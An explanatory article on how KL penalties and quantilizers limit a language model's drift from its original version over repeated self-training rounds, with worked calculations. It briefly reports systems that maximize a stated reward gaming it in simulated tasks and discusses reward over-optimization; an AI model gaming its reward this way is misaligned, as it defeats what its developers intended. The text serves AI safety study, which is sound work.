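# Penalizing divergence from the original model as a limit on drift in repeated self-training

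## What are self-training loops, KL penalties and quantilizers?

Self-training is a way to improve a language model using text it generated. A developer samples outputs from the model, scores them with an automatic reward, and trains the model on the ones that score well. The updated model then generates the next batch, and repeating this cycle makes a self-training loop. The model before the first round is the base model, written π₀.

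Small changes can accumulate over repeated rounds of self-training. Suppose a developer runs ten rounds and the model changes only slightly in each one. The tenth model may still behave quite unlike the base model, π₀, because nothing in the procedure limits the total change over ten rounds, let alone a hundred. One proposed remedy is to subtract from the reward, in every round, an amount that grows as the model's outputs diverge from those of π₀. This amount is called a KL penalty because the divergence is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

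The quantilizer, a selection rule from the AI safety literature, is a useful comparison for judging whether a KL penalty keeps total drift small. It has a proven limit on how far one act of selection can shift behaviour away from a trusted starting point.

### One round of self-training

The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) divides the loop into generation, reward and optimization. To track a model's drift, it is better to split the reward stage in two, which gives four steps.

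1. Sample. The current model writes many outputs for each prompt in a set, say 64 attempted solutions to each of a thousand mathematics problems.
2. Score. A reward function attaches a number to every output. It may be a program that checks the final answer, a second model that predicts human preferences, or the model itself acting as judge.
3. Select. The developer decides how much each output should count. A hard filter keeps outputs above a reward threshold and discards the rest, and the share that it keeps is the acceptance rate. Other methods keep everything and weight it by score, or rank outputs in pairs.
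4. Train. The developer adjusts the model's weights so that the selected outputs become more probable. The result is the model that samples in the next round.

The choice of filter largely determines what the model learns. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two examples from 2022: STaR, a method for bootstrapping reasoning, keeps solutions whose final answer is correct, while Constitutional AI selects outputs that adhere to a set of safety principles. The procedure is a loop because it returns to step one with a changed model. Self-Instruct, an earlier method, also generates and filters text, but it does so only once, from a fixed model, before a single round of training, so the survey puts it in a different category.

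Self-training methods differ in how sharply they separate one round from the next. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) introduced ReST-EM, in which each iteration has a Generate step and an Improve step. All the data for an iteration come from the fixed model that the previous iteration produced. Standard reinforcement learning updates the model continuously and always samples from the latest version, so a "round" can be as short as one update.

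A more recent design, *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), keeps two sets of weights from round to round, one for a student and one for a teacher. The teacher is a running average of the student over many training steps. It writes the problems, supplies word-by-word targets for the student's attempts, and judges the data. Averaging steadies training because an improvement has to persist across batches before it enters the teacher. But the average gives ever less weight to the starting weights. After enough rounds the teacher follows the student however far it has moved, so averaging slows drift but doesn't cap it.

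A self-training loop may not stabilize by itself. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* points out that when one model both generates and judges, the loop may amplify that model's systematic biases. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the wider field, concludes that optimization dynamics can be enough to make self-training go backwards, even without a flawed reward, and that the loop does not stabilize itself even where answers are easy to check.

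A developer can apply a KL penalty at two of the four steps in a round. At the scoring step, the developer can lower each output's reward according to how much more likely the output is under the current model than under some earlier one. At the training step, the developer can add the divergence from the earlier model to the training loss. The plain filter-and-train recipe has neither penalty, since it filters outputs only by score and trains the model to imitate those that remain. A third option is to use no penalty and stop the run once the divergence reaches a set threshold. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that explicit penalties often change little in practice compared with stopping early in this way.

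Every KL penalty also needs a reference model to measure divergence from. The reference is a frozen anchor if it stays the base model in every round, and a moving anchor if the developer replaces it with the latest model, either each round or every so often. The original recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback penalizes divergence from the model that training started with. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes a variant of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, that instead penalizes divergence from the previous iterate. The two formulas differ by only one subscript, but the choice of reference matters a great deal over many rounds.

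### KL divergence and its units

Take a model π and a reference π₀, each of which assigns a probability to every possible output y. The density ratio π(y)/π₀(y) is the number of times likelier the output has become: 1 means no change, 10 means a tenfold rise. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio, over outputs that the new model produces:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

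With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. Suppose a base model answers a certain question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and after training the split is 90 to 10. "Yes" has a density ratio of 1.8 and "no" a ratio of 0.2, so the divergence is

0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2 = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

If the model always answered "yes", the divergence would be log 2, or 0.693 nats, the maximum for a fifty-fifty base with two outcomes. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is infinite if π ever produces an output to which π₀ assigns zero probability.

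Unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence depends on which model's outputs are averaged over. In the same example, averaging over the base model's outputs gives 0.511 nats instead of 0.368. The penalties discussed here all average over the new model's outputs. Total drift means KL(π_T‖π₀), the divergence of the model after T rounds from the base model.

For a language model, two further choices affect what a quoted figure means, and papers are not always careful to state them.

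A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token has its own distribution given the text so far, so KL divergence can be computed at each position or for the whole output. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states that the whole-output KL exactly equals the expected sum of the per-token KLs, with the expectation over text that the new model writes. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that practitioners commonly estimate the whole-output KL through this sum. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token output, which means that the new model's outputs are about 150 times likelier than under the original model (in the geometric average). The comparison with quantilizers concerns whole outputs, so a per-token average must first be multiplied by the number of tokens.

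The identity holds for the KL values, but developers can easily lose it in the code that minimizes them. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the gradient of the whole-output KL attributes to each token the divergence of everything that follows it. This is correct because an early word can steer the model into passages where it departs far from the reference. If the developer differentiates the per-token terms separately, each token is penalized only for its own divergence. Two programs can then report the same KL but push the model in different directions. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* describes a way to avoid this problem by treating each token's penalty as a negative reward at that step, with the ordinary reward given at the end of the text. The learning algorithm then sums the later penalties along with the later rewards.

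The second choice is whether to limit the divergence on every prompt or only the average over prompts. Each prompt x has its own output distribution, and hence its own divergence, and training normally controls only the average. This is a much weaker limit than one on every prompt. If a model is unchanged on 99 prompts out of 100 and 20 nats away from the base model on the last, the average is 0.2 nats.

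### What a KL penalty aims at

With these definitions, the standard objective for penalized training is

E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where E_π[r(y)] is the expected reward of the model's outputs and β is the penalty strength. A β of 0.1 means that one nat of divergence costs as much as a tenth of a unit of reward.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that without the second term, the model that maximizes expected reward puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse. More exploration or a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would not prevent it, because the optimum would still be a collapsed model. Collapse is undesirable even when the remaining output is good, because the model can write nothing else.

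The penalized objective has a quite different optimum, and a short calculation finds it exactly. Write out the KL term and gather everything under one logarithm:

E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀) = −β · E_π[ log( π(y) / (π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ) ].

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution. It lacks only the right total, so let Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) and define

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

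Substituting gives

E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof with β explicit, and describes the result as long known in the literature on control as inference.

The distribution π* is the exponential tilt of the base model, which means it multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. If one output scores higher than another by an amount d, the tilt multiplies the odds between them by exp(d/β). In the yes-or-no example, suppose "yes" has a reward of 1 and "no" a reward of 0. With β = 1, the odds shift from 1:1 to about 2.7:1, so the model says "yes" 73% of the time, and its KL divergence from the base model is 0.11 nats. With β = 0.455,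 the odds become 9:1, which is the earlier 90 to 10 split. With β = 0.1, they become about 22,000:1, and the model has nearly collapsed to always saying "yes". As β grows without limit, π* approaches the base model.

When the objective averages over prompts, a model that can produce any distribution of answers can maximize each prompt's term separately, so the optimum is a separate tilt for each prompt. The distribution moves further from the original model's on prompts where the reward varies widely than on prompts where all answers score about the same.

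Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilt as a Bayesian update. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by a likelihood and divides by a constant so that the total is one. The tilt has the same form, with π₀ as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood and π* as the posterior. If rewards are never above zero, exp(r(y)) can be read as the probability that an output y is acceptable. For example, if the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, then with β = 1 the optimum is the base model's own distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive. This describes the optimum as a prior updated on evidence, without reference to reward maximization. The penalty strength determines how much the evidence changes the prior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adopts the same reading and observes that strong penalties produce a modest update.

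The Bayesian reading also applies to filters. If the evidence is a yes or no, such as whether a text avoids swearing, outputs that fail have zero probability in the posterior, and the rest keep the same probabilities relative to each other. Korbak and colleagues note that one can sample from such a posterior by rejection sampling, which means discarding unacceptable outputs and drawing again. Applying a hard filter to the base model's outputs also samples from this posterior.

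The Bayesian interpretation also suggests a problem with repetition. A Bayesian should update on a piece of evidence only once, but a loop that keeps the same reward and uses each round's posterior as the next round's prior updates on the same evidence every round.

The tilt is the optimum over all distributions, but a neural network with a fixed number of weights may be unable to represent it, in which case training can at best approximate it. The theory also explains little about the path that training takes. For example, Korbak and colleagues cite an experimental finding that expected reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during training, but their account does not explain why.

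### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016). It is meant to get useful work from a system whose utility function, the score by which it ranks actions, leaves out things that people care about. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, gives the example of a system that is tasked with making money on the stock market but whose utility function doesn't account for causing a crash. A system that picks the highest-scoring action may choose one that causes this kind of harm.

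Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and samples from that slice in proportion to the base probabilities. One could approximate a 0.1-quantilizer by drawing a thousand actions from the base distribution, ranking them, and picking one of the best hundred at random. At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches picking the best action in the base distribution.

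A precise definition has to deal with an action that straddles the cut. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives one. With π₀ as the base distribution, the quantilizer's distribution Q is as follows:

- for each action ranked above the cut, Q(a) = π₀(a)/q;
- for the action at the cut, Q(a) is whatever probability remains;
- for each action below the cut, Q(a) = 0.

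Suppose four actions, ordered from worst to best, have base probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and a quantilizer uses q = 0.1. It chooses the best action with probability 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. The second-best action gets the remaining 0.5, because only 0.05 of its base probability falls within the top 0.1. The other two actions get zero probability.

Three results follow from this definition, and none takes more than a few lines.

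The density ratio Q(a)/π₀(a) is at most 1/q. It equals 1/q for actions above the cut and zero for actions below it. The action at the cut receives the remaining probability, which is 1 minus the total probability under Q of the actions above it. Together, the cut action and those above it have a base probability of at least q, or the cut would lie lower. The cut action's own base probability is therefore at least q minus the total base probability of the actions above it. Dividing both sides by q shows that π₀(a)/q is at least the remaining probability, so Q(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q at the cut too. In the example, the ratio at the cut is 0.5/0.15, or 3.3, which is below the limit of 10.

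Any non-negative cost rises at most 1/q-fold in expectation. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm that an action does, which may be completely unknown to whoever wrote the utility function. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (π₀(a)/q) · c(a) = E_π₀[c] / q.

Under Taylor's cost theorem, a 0.1-quantilizer's cost is on average at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. The bound is useful because it holds even if nobody knows the cost function c.

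When the top slice has base probability exactly q, every action that Q can choose has the same density ratio, 1/q, so the KL divergence is exactly log(1/q). That is 2.30 nats for q = 0.1 and 4.61 for q = 0.01. The divergence is smaller when an action straddles the cut. In the example with four actions, it is 0.5 · log 10 + 0.5 · log 3.33, or 1.75 nats. A language model spreads its probability over so many possible outputs that a single output at the cut usually has little effect on the divergence, but ties in the reward can have a larger one. Suppose 30% of a model's answers to a problem are correct and the reward is 1 for any correct answer, so that all the correct answers tie. If a 0.1-quantilizer breaks the tie arbitrarily, as Carey's definition allows, the divergence is still about 2.30 nats. If it shares the probability among all the correct answers, the divergence is log(1/0.3), or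 1.20 nats.

The cost theorem requires that c never be negative. Carey considers hidden effects that can also be beneficial, up to some maximum benefit b for each action. A base distribution might then have a small average harm k only because large hidden benefits offset large hidden harms, and a quantilizer could select the harmful actions and leave out the beneficial ones. The upper bound on expected harm therefore rises from k/q to k/q + b(1 − q)/q. With q = 0.1 and b = 1, the extra term is 9. If the hidden benefits have no maximum, there is no guarantee except for pure imitation.

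Where the restriction does hold, no rule does better than a quantilizer. Under any rule, the worst case is that all of the hidden cost comes from the action whose probability the rule raised by the largest factor. The expected cost then rises by exactly that factor, so worst-case protection depends only on the maximum density ratio. For a given maximum, a rule gets the most utility by raising the probabilities of the highest-utility actions to that limit and dropping the rest, which is what a quantilizer does.

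A quantilizer and a KL penalty also differ in how they measure divergence from the original model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) treats the two as closely related approaches, and the post *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the exact relation using Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order. At order one, it is the KL divergence, the average log ratio of the new model's probabilities to the original's, and penalizing it yields the exponential tilt. At infinite order, it is the logarithm of the largest such ratio, and penalizing it yields a quantilizer.

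The difference is clear on a task where the base distribution rarely produces a correct answer. Suppose it fills in a Sudoku grid correctly once in a million attempts. A 0.1-quantilizer will succeed at most once in 100,000. A tilt with a reward of 1 for a solved grid and β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of success by about 485 million, so it solves the puzzle more than 99% of the time, with a density ratio of nearly a million on the correct grid. That is useful if the rare output is a solved Sudoku. A ceiling of 1/q on the density ratio keeps the KL divergence at or below log(1/q), but a limit on KL divergence does not impose the same ceiling on the density ratio. A divergence of 2.30 nats, or log(10), is an average, so particular outputs can still become far more than ten times as likely.

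Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks (a car in a valley, a hopping robot and a pinball game) with rewards that only roughly matched the real goal. Systems that maximized the stated reward gamed it in all three tasks, and quantilizers did better than those systems on the real goal. A 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one where the theorem applied. Carey points to two gaps between theory and practice, both of which also exist in a self-training loop. The system has only samples from the base distribution, and the network it trains only approximates Q.

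### The conditions on the guarantee

Taylor's guarantee is relative to the base distribution, so that distribution has to be safe to sample from. If one output in a thousand is a disaster, a 0.01-quantilizer may produce a disaster up to one time in ten, and will reach that rate if the disasters all score well enough. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to drawing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random draw from a big enough selection is very likely to be fine, even though nobody has checked any particular apple. *Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from, and warns that selecting more strongly seems to improve performance until the method fails, possibly suddenly. In a self-training loop, the natural candidate for the trusted distribution is π₀, because people can inspect its outputs before the first round.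 There is no similar independent reason to trust the model produced by round five.

The guarantee also covers only a single selection. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Each selection can contribute a factor of 1/q, and these factors can multiply from one selection to the next. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds a successor. A self-training loop builds a successor in every round, and the trusted distribution stays in place only if the developer keeps returning to it.

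## How far does the model drift when each round is tied only to the previous one?

With a moving anchor, only the first round's penalty measures divergence from π₀. If each round reaches the exact optimum of its objective, we can derive the model that the loop produces by induction, then calculate its total drift.

### Each round adds another tilt

In round t + 1 the developer maximizes E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_t), where π_t is the previous round's model. The optimum is the exponential tilt of π_t. Writing ∝ for "proportional to",

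π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

After one round the model is π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), up to a constant. Suppose that after t rounds it is π₀(y) · exp(t·r(y)/β), again up to a constant. The next round multiplies this by another exp(r(y)/β), and the exponent becomes (t + 1)·r(y)/β. So after T rounds

π_T(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(T·r(y)/β).

A single round with π₀ as the reference and a penalty strength of β/T would produce the same model as these T rounds. In the earlier yes-or-no example, ten rounds at β = 1 give odds of about 22,000:1, the same near-collapse as one round at β = 0.1. The formula also quantifies the double-counting problem in the Bayesian reading, since a loop that updates on the same evidence T times multiplies the log odds from that evidence by T.

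*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves the identity for a loop that samples from the latest model, weights the samples by exp(r/β) and fine-tunes on them. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) also derives it, and compares it with two training runs on a summarization task. One run kept its reference fixed and used β = 0.06. The other used β = 0.3 and reset its reference to the current model every 200 steps. Since 0.3 is five times 0.06, the second run should match the first after about five resets, and around that point the two did have similar scores from the reward model they were training on. However, the run with resets scored higher on a separate reward model that stood in for true quality, which the identity didn't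 predict.

A reported β therefore means little for a loop that resets its reference model unless the number of resets is also reported. In their summarization experiments, Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best β between 0.03 and 0.1 without resets and between 0.2 and 0.4 with them. The higher values limit drift more tightly between resets, but after enough resets they allow more total drift from the original model than the lower values do without resets.

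Tilts accumulate even when the reward changes between rounds. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses self-play fine-tuning, in which each round's reward favours expert-written answers over the current model's own, and so changes as the model improves. Each round still tilts the previous model, so the final exponent is the sum of all the rounds' rewards, divided by β. When rewards from different rounds push an output's probability in opposite directions, their effects partly cancel. A bias that persists from round to round, such as a judge's preference for long answers, accumulates in full.

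### Repeated filtering

Hard filters compound in a similar way. Suppose a developer keeps the best tenth of π₀'s outputs, ranked by some reward, and trains a new model that samples exactly from that tenth. If the developer then keeps the best tenth of the new model's outputs, ranked by the same reward, the remaining outputs are from the best hundredth of what π₀ would have written.

Keeping the top fraction q of outputs in each round leaves the top q² of the base distribution after two rounds and the top q^T after T rounds. If no outputs tie, every surviving output has a density ratio of (1/q)^T relative to the base distribution, so the total drift is T · log(1/q). With q = 0.1 and T = 5, the drift is 11.5 nats, the same as for one quantilizer with q = 0.00001. Taylor's limit on expected harm rises from 10 times the base distribution's expected harm after one round to 100,000 times after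 five.

Best-of-N sampling, which draws N outputs and returns the one with the highest reward, behaves much like this. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out that best-of-N sampling from a best-of-N distribution is best-of-N² sampling from the original, because the best of N winners, each the best of N draws, is the best of all N² draws. After M rounds the result is best-of-N^M. They use this fact in a training method where the model learns to imitate best-of-2 sampling from an anchor, the current model becomes the new anchor, and the process repeats. Ten such rounds amount to best-of-1,024.

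They take small steps because a large N needs many samples per prompt and magnifies errors in the estimated ranking. They also note that N controls the strength of regularization, and that too large an N eventually over-optimizes the reward. Fixing N at 2 in each round doesn't remove that risk, because the effective N doubles whenever the anchor moves.

Total drift from the original model can grow faster than the sum of the divergences between rounds. When outputs are numerous and never tie, best-of-N sampling multiplies the density of an output that beats a fraction u of the original model's outputs by N·u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the best-of-N outputs gives a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N. One round of best-of-2 therefore produces a divergence of 0.19 nats. Ten rounds, each sampling from the previous round's model, are equivalent to best-of-1024 and produce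 a divergence of 5.93 nats from the original model, about three times the 1.93 nats obtained by adding up the rounds.

### Why small steps do not bound the total

Unlike ordinary distances, KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, which says that the direct distance between two points is never longer than the distance through a third. Total drift from the original model can therefore exceed T·ε nats after T rounds, even if each round moves the model at most ε nats from the previous one.

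*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* gives a counterexample with two outcomes. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, a base model trained to imitate that person takes it 1% of the time, and a further-trained model behaves exactly like the base model. The further-trained model has zero divergence from the base model, and the trusted person's divergence from the base model is 0.01 nats. But the further-trained model's divergence from the trusted person is infinite, because it sometimes takes an action that the person never takes.

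In that example, both small divergences use the base model as their reference. In a loop, each model is compared to the one before, and this can fail just as badly. Suppose π₀ produces some output with probability 10⁻²⁰, π₁ with probability 0.01 and π₂ with probability 0.1, and everything else is a single alternative. The divergence is 0.40 nats for the first step and 0.14 for the second, but the drift from π₀ to π₂ is 4.28 nats, nearly eight times their sum. The first divergence is small because π₁ still produces the output rarely, so its huge log ratio gets little weight in the average. The second is small because the penalty compares 0.1 with 0.01 rather than with the original 10⁻²⁰. With more extreme probabilities, the total drift can be arbitrarily large while both steps stay small.

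For exact tilts with a fixed reward, one can say precisely how much the steps leave out. Split log(π_{t+1}/π₀) into log(π_{t+1}/π_t) plus log(π_t/π₀), and average both over the outputs of π_{t+1}. The first part gives the latest step's divergence. The second part is t·r(y)/β minus a constant, and its average differs from the old drift only because the expected reward has changed. With E_t[r] for the expected reward of π_t,

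KL(π_{t+1}‖π₀) = KL(π_t‖π₀) + KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t) + (t/β) · (E_{t+1}[r] − E_t[r]).

A penalty with a moving anchor leaves out the last term. That term can't be negative because, as Shu and colleagues show, expected reward rises along the path of tilts at a rate equal to the variance of the reward. So total drift is at least the sum of the steps, and exceeds it from the second round on as long as the reward is still improving. In the yes-or-no example with β = 1, the first two steps are 0.11 and 0.07 nats. The total drift after both is 0.33 nats, and the remaining 0.15 is the rise in the probability of "yes" from 73% to 88%.

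A normal distribution of rewards makes the gap easy to calculate. Suppose the rewards of the base model's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Tilting by exp(r/β) multiplies the density exp(−r²/2) by exp(r/β), and completing the square gives

exp(−r²/2 + r/β) ∝ exp(−(r − 1/β)²/2).

The tilt raises the mean by 1/β and leaves the variance unchanged. Two normal distributions with variance 1 and means d apart have a KL divergence of d²/2. This is also the divergence between the two models' outputs, since the tilt changes an output's probability only through its reward. Each round's model therefore has a divergence of 1/(2β²) from the previous one. After T rounds the mean is T/β, so the total drift from the original model is T²/(2β²).

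With β = 2, each round's model diverges from the previous one by 0.125 nats. After ten rounds, these divergences sum to 1.25 nats, but the total drift from the original model is 12.5 nats. After a hundred rounds, the sum is 12.5 nats and the total drift is 1,250 nats. A developer who monitored only the divergence from the previous model would see 0.125 nats every round.

The total grows with T² in this example because the square roots of the divergences add. Gaussian distributions do obey a weaker form of the triangle inequality. *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (2021) proves that if two successive steps between Gaussians have divergences of at most ε₁ and ε₂, the divergence between the first and last distributions is below ε₁ + ε₂ plus further terms that depend only on ε₁ and ε₂, however many dimensions there are. This limits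 drift over two steps, but drift can still grow with T² over many steps, since the T² example is itself Gaussian. For general distributions, including those over text, the chain with two outcomes rules out any such limit, even for two steps.

### The largest density ratio does add

Drift is easier to bound when it is measured by the log density ratio for each output. The total, log(π_T/π₀), is exactly the sum of the log density ratios from each round, so limits on the individual rounds add up to a limit on the total.

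Under an exact tilt, the log ratio for one round is r(y)/β − log Z. Since Z is an average of exp(r/β), log Z lies between the lowest and highest values of r/β. The log ratio is therefore at most R/β, where R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward. After T rounds, no output is more than exp(T·R/β) times as likely as under the base model. KL divergence is an average of log ratios, so total drift is also at most T·R/β.

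With R = 1 and β = 1, the model can drift at most 10 nats in ten rounds, and the largest density ratio is at most about 22,000. This is consistent with the T² example, where the distribution is normal and the reward has no maximum, so R is infinite. When rewards are bounded, drift can grow quadratically in the early rounds but must slow later.

Like a quantilizer, a loop with a moving anchor therefore has a guaranteed limit on how much it can multiply any hidden non-negative cost, but this limit grows exponentially with the number of rounds. At R = 1 and β = 1, the limit is a factor of 2.7 after one round, 148 after five and about 485 million after twenty.

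### Where drift stops by itself

A fixed pass/fail reward is an exception. Let the reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and let p be the share of the base model's answers to a prompt that are correct. Every correct answer gets the same factor from the tilt, so correct answers keep their probabilities relative to one another, and so do incorrect ones. Only the success rate changes. Putting β/T into the one-round formula of Shu and colleagues gives the success rate after T rounds:

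p_T = p·exp(T/β) / (1 − p + p·exp(T/β)).

The density ratio for correct answers is p_T/p, which is at most 1/p because p_T can't exceed 1. Incorrect answers have become less likely, so their ratio is below 1. The average log ratio is therefore at most log(1/p), no matter how many rounds the developer runs.

If 30% of the base model's answers are correct and β = 1, one round raises the success rate to 54% and produces 0.12 nats of drift. After ten rounds, the success rate is 99.99% and total drift is 1.20 nats, which equals log(1/0.3) to two decimal places. A thousand more rounds would change almost nothing, because nearly every answer already receives the same reward. If the base model is correct only 1% of the time, the ceiling on drift is 4.6 nats, the same as the drift of a 0.01-quantilizer. For a Sudoku that the base model solves once in a million attempts, the ceiling is 13.8 nats.

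*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) applies the same reduction to GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used to train models to reason. GRPO rescales rewards as the success rate changes, so its tilt varies between iterations, but each prompt's success rate still follows its own recursion. The ceiling holds for tilts of any size, as long as training raises the success rate and treats all passing answers alike and all failing answers alike.

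Graded rewards also put a ceiling on drift, but it is often too high to be useful. Repeated tilting eventually concentrates the model on the outputs with the highest reward, and drift approaches log(1/p), where p is now the total probability the base model gives those outputs. Pass/fail rewards have low ceilings because so many outputs share the highest reward. With a graded reward, the highest-scoring output may be a single 500-token text. If the base model gives each of its tokens a probability of one half, the ceiling is 347 nats.

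The ceiling also rises if the test gets harder. If a developer makes the test harder every round, so that only half of the current model's outputs pass, and trains the next model only on those, the process is the repeated filter with q = 0.5. Each round then adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the divergence from the original model, and ten rounds add 6.9 nats.

### What moving the anchor is for

In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) treat the choice of reference model as a choice of objective. If the reference stays at π₀, the loop optimizes reward minus the KL penalty. If the reference moves every round, the penalty restrains each update but not their sum, so the loop optimizes the reward alone and the model can move far from π₀. They find the second objective attractive for mathematics, where a program can check the final answer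 and the reward is easier to interpret than in open-ended chat. They also acknowledge a drawback, since strong regularization toward π₀ is known to reduce overfitting and the forgetting of skills outside the training domain.

The procedure comes from mirror descent, an optimization method that approaches a distant optimum by solving a series of small problems, each with a penalty for moving far from the current point. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) describes the version for language models, in which each step is the tilt of the current model. The normalizing constant is hard to compute in practice, and one shortcut replaces its logarithm with a term based on the average reward of sampled answers. Actual training rounds therefore only approximate the exact tilts that the β/T identity requires.

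Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that repeatedly resetting the reference lets a developer keep the penalty strong, which makes each stage easy to solve, and still reach nearly the highest possible reward. A frozen anchor can't do both, because finishing within ε of the best reward requires a penalty strength of order ε or smaller, and they construct a case in which a penalty that weak fails to keep training on a good path. Their guarantees cover how much reward the model earns and how quickly, but don't limit its distance from π₀. A model that ends up with nearly all its probability on the best answers still satisfies them.

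Shu and colleagues also argue that a loop that refreshes its sampler finds rare correct answers sooner than one that keeps drawing from π₀. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the reward is pass/fail and β = 1. Drawing 320 answers from π₀ gives a 27% chance of seeing at least one correct solution. Drawing 64 from each of five successive models, starting with π₀, raises that chance to 99.5%, because the success rate grows to about 5% by the fifth model.

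That comparison assumes exact tilts, which raise the probability of correct answers even if none has been sampled. In practice, a first round of 64 attempts has only a 6% chance of containing a correct solution, and without one the model can't learn from the reward on that problem.

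## Does a penalty toward the original model bound the total drift?

A penalty toward the original model π₀ bounds the total drift if the reward has a limited range and each round's model scores at least as well as π₀ on the penalized objective. The total drift from π₀ is then at most R/β nats after any number of rounds, where R is the reward range and β is the penalty strength. For example, with R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 10 nats.

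The proof takes two lines of algebra. Published results give a tighter bound for a model that reaches the exact optimum. The bound weakens or fails if the reward's scale can grow from round to round.

### A fixed reward moves the model only once

If the penalty is always measured against the original model π₀, the developer maximizes E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀) in every round. The latest model may generate the samples, but it does not appear in the objective. If the reward also stays the same, every round has the same unique solution, the exponential tilt of π₀. An exact optimizer reaches this solution in the first round, so further rounds don't change the model.

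In the yes-or-no example with β = 1 and a frozen anchor, the model says "yes" 73% of the time after both the first and tenth rounds, and the total drift is 0.11 nats. With a moving anchor, the odds of "yes" reach 22,000:1 by the tenth round. In Bayesian terms, each round with a frozen anchor starts from the original prior, so the evidence counts only once.

The penalty also limits the reward, no matter how many rounds are run. If 30% of the base model's answers are correct and β = 1, the success rate stops at 54%, and only a weaker penalty, which allows more drift, can raise it. Huang and colleagues avoid this trade-off by resetting the reference. Real training rarely reaches the optimum in one round, so later rounds can still bring the model closer to it.

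### Models that fall short of the optimum

The R/β limit does not require an exact optimum. The base model has zero divergence from itself, so its penalized score is just its expected reward. Suppose a later model π scores at least as well:

E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀) ≥ E_π₀[r].

Rearranging gives

KL(π‖π₀) ≤ (E_π[r] − E_π₀[r]) / β ≤ R/β.

The last step holds because expected reward can't rise by more than the reward's range. The middle expression is often much smaller than the final bound. If the base model already averages 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, training can raise that average by at most 0.3, so β = 0.1 limits drift to 3 nats.

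If π's penalized score is below the base model's by ε, the same algebra gives a limit of (R + ε)/β, so poor optimization loosens the limit gradually. A model's penalized score falls short of the best possible by β · KL(π‖π*), by the identity that gave the exact tilt π*. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, and Shu and colleagues also state this identity. With β = 0.1, a model that scores 0.05 below the best is 0.5 nats from the tilt. Even if the tilt scored no better than the base model, the limit on drift from π₀ would rise only from 10 nats to 10.5.

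*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) steers a model while it generates text instead of retraining it. Its limit on divergence from the reference model also grows in proportion to the maximum reward and shrinks as the penalty gets stronger.

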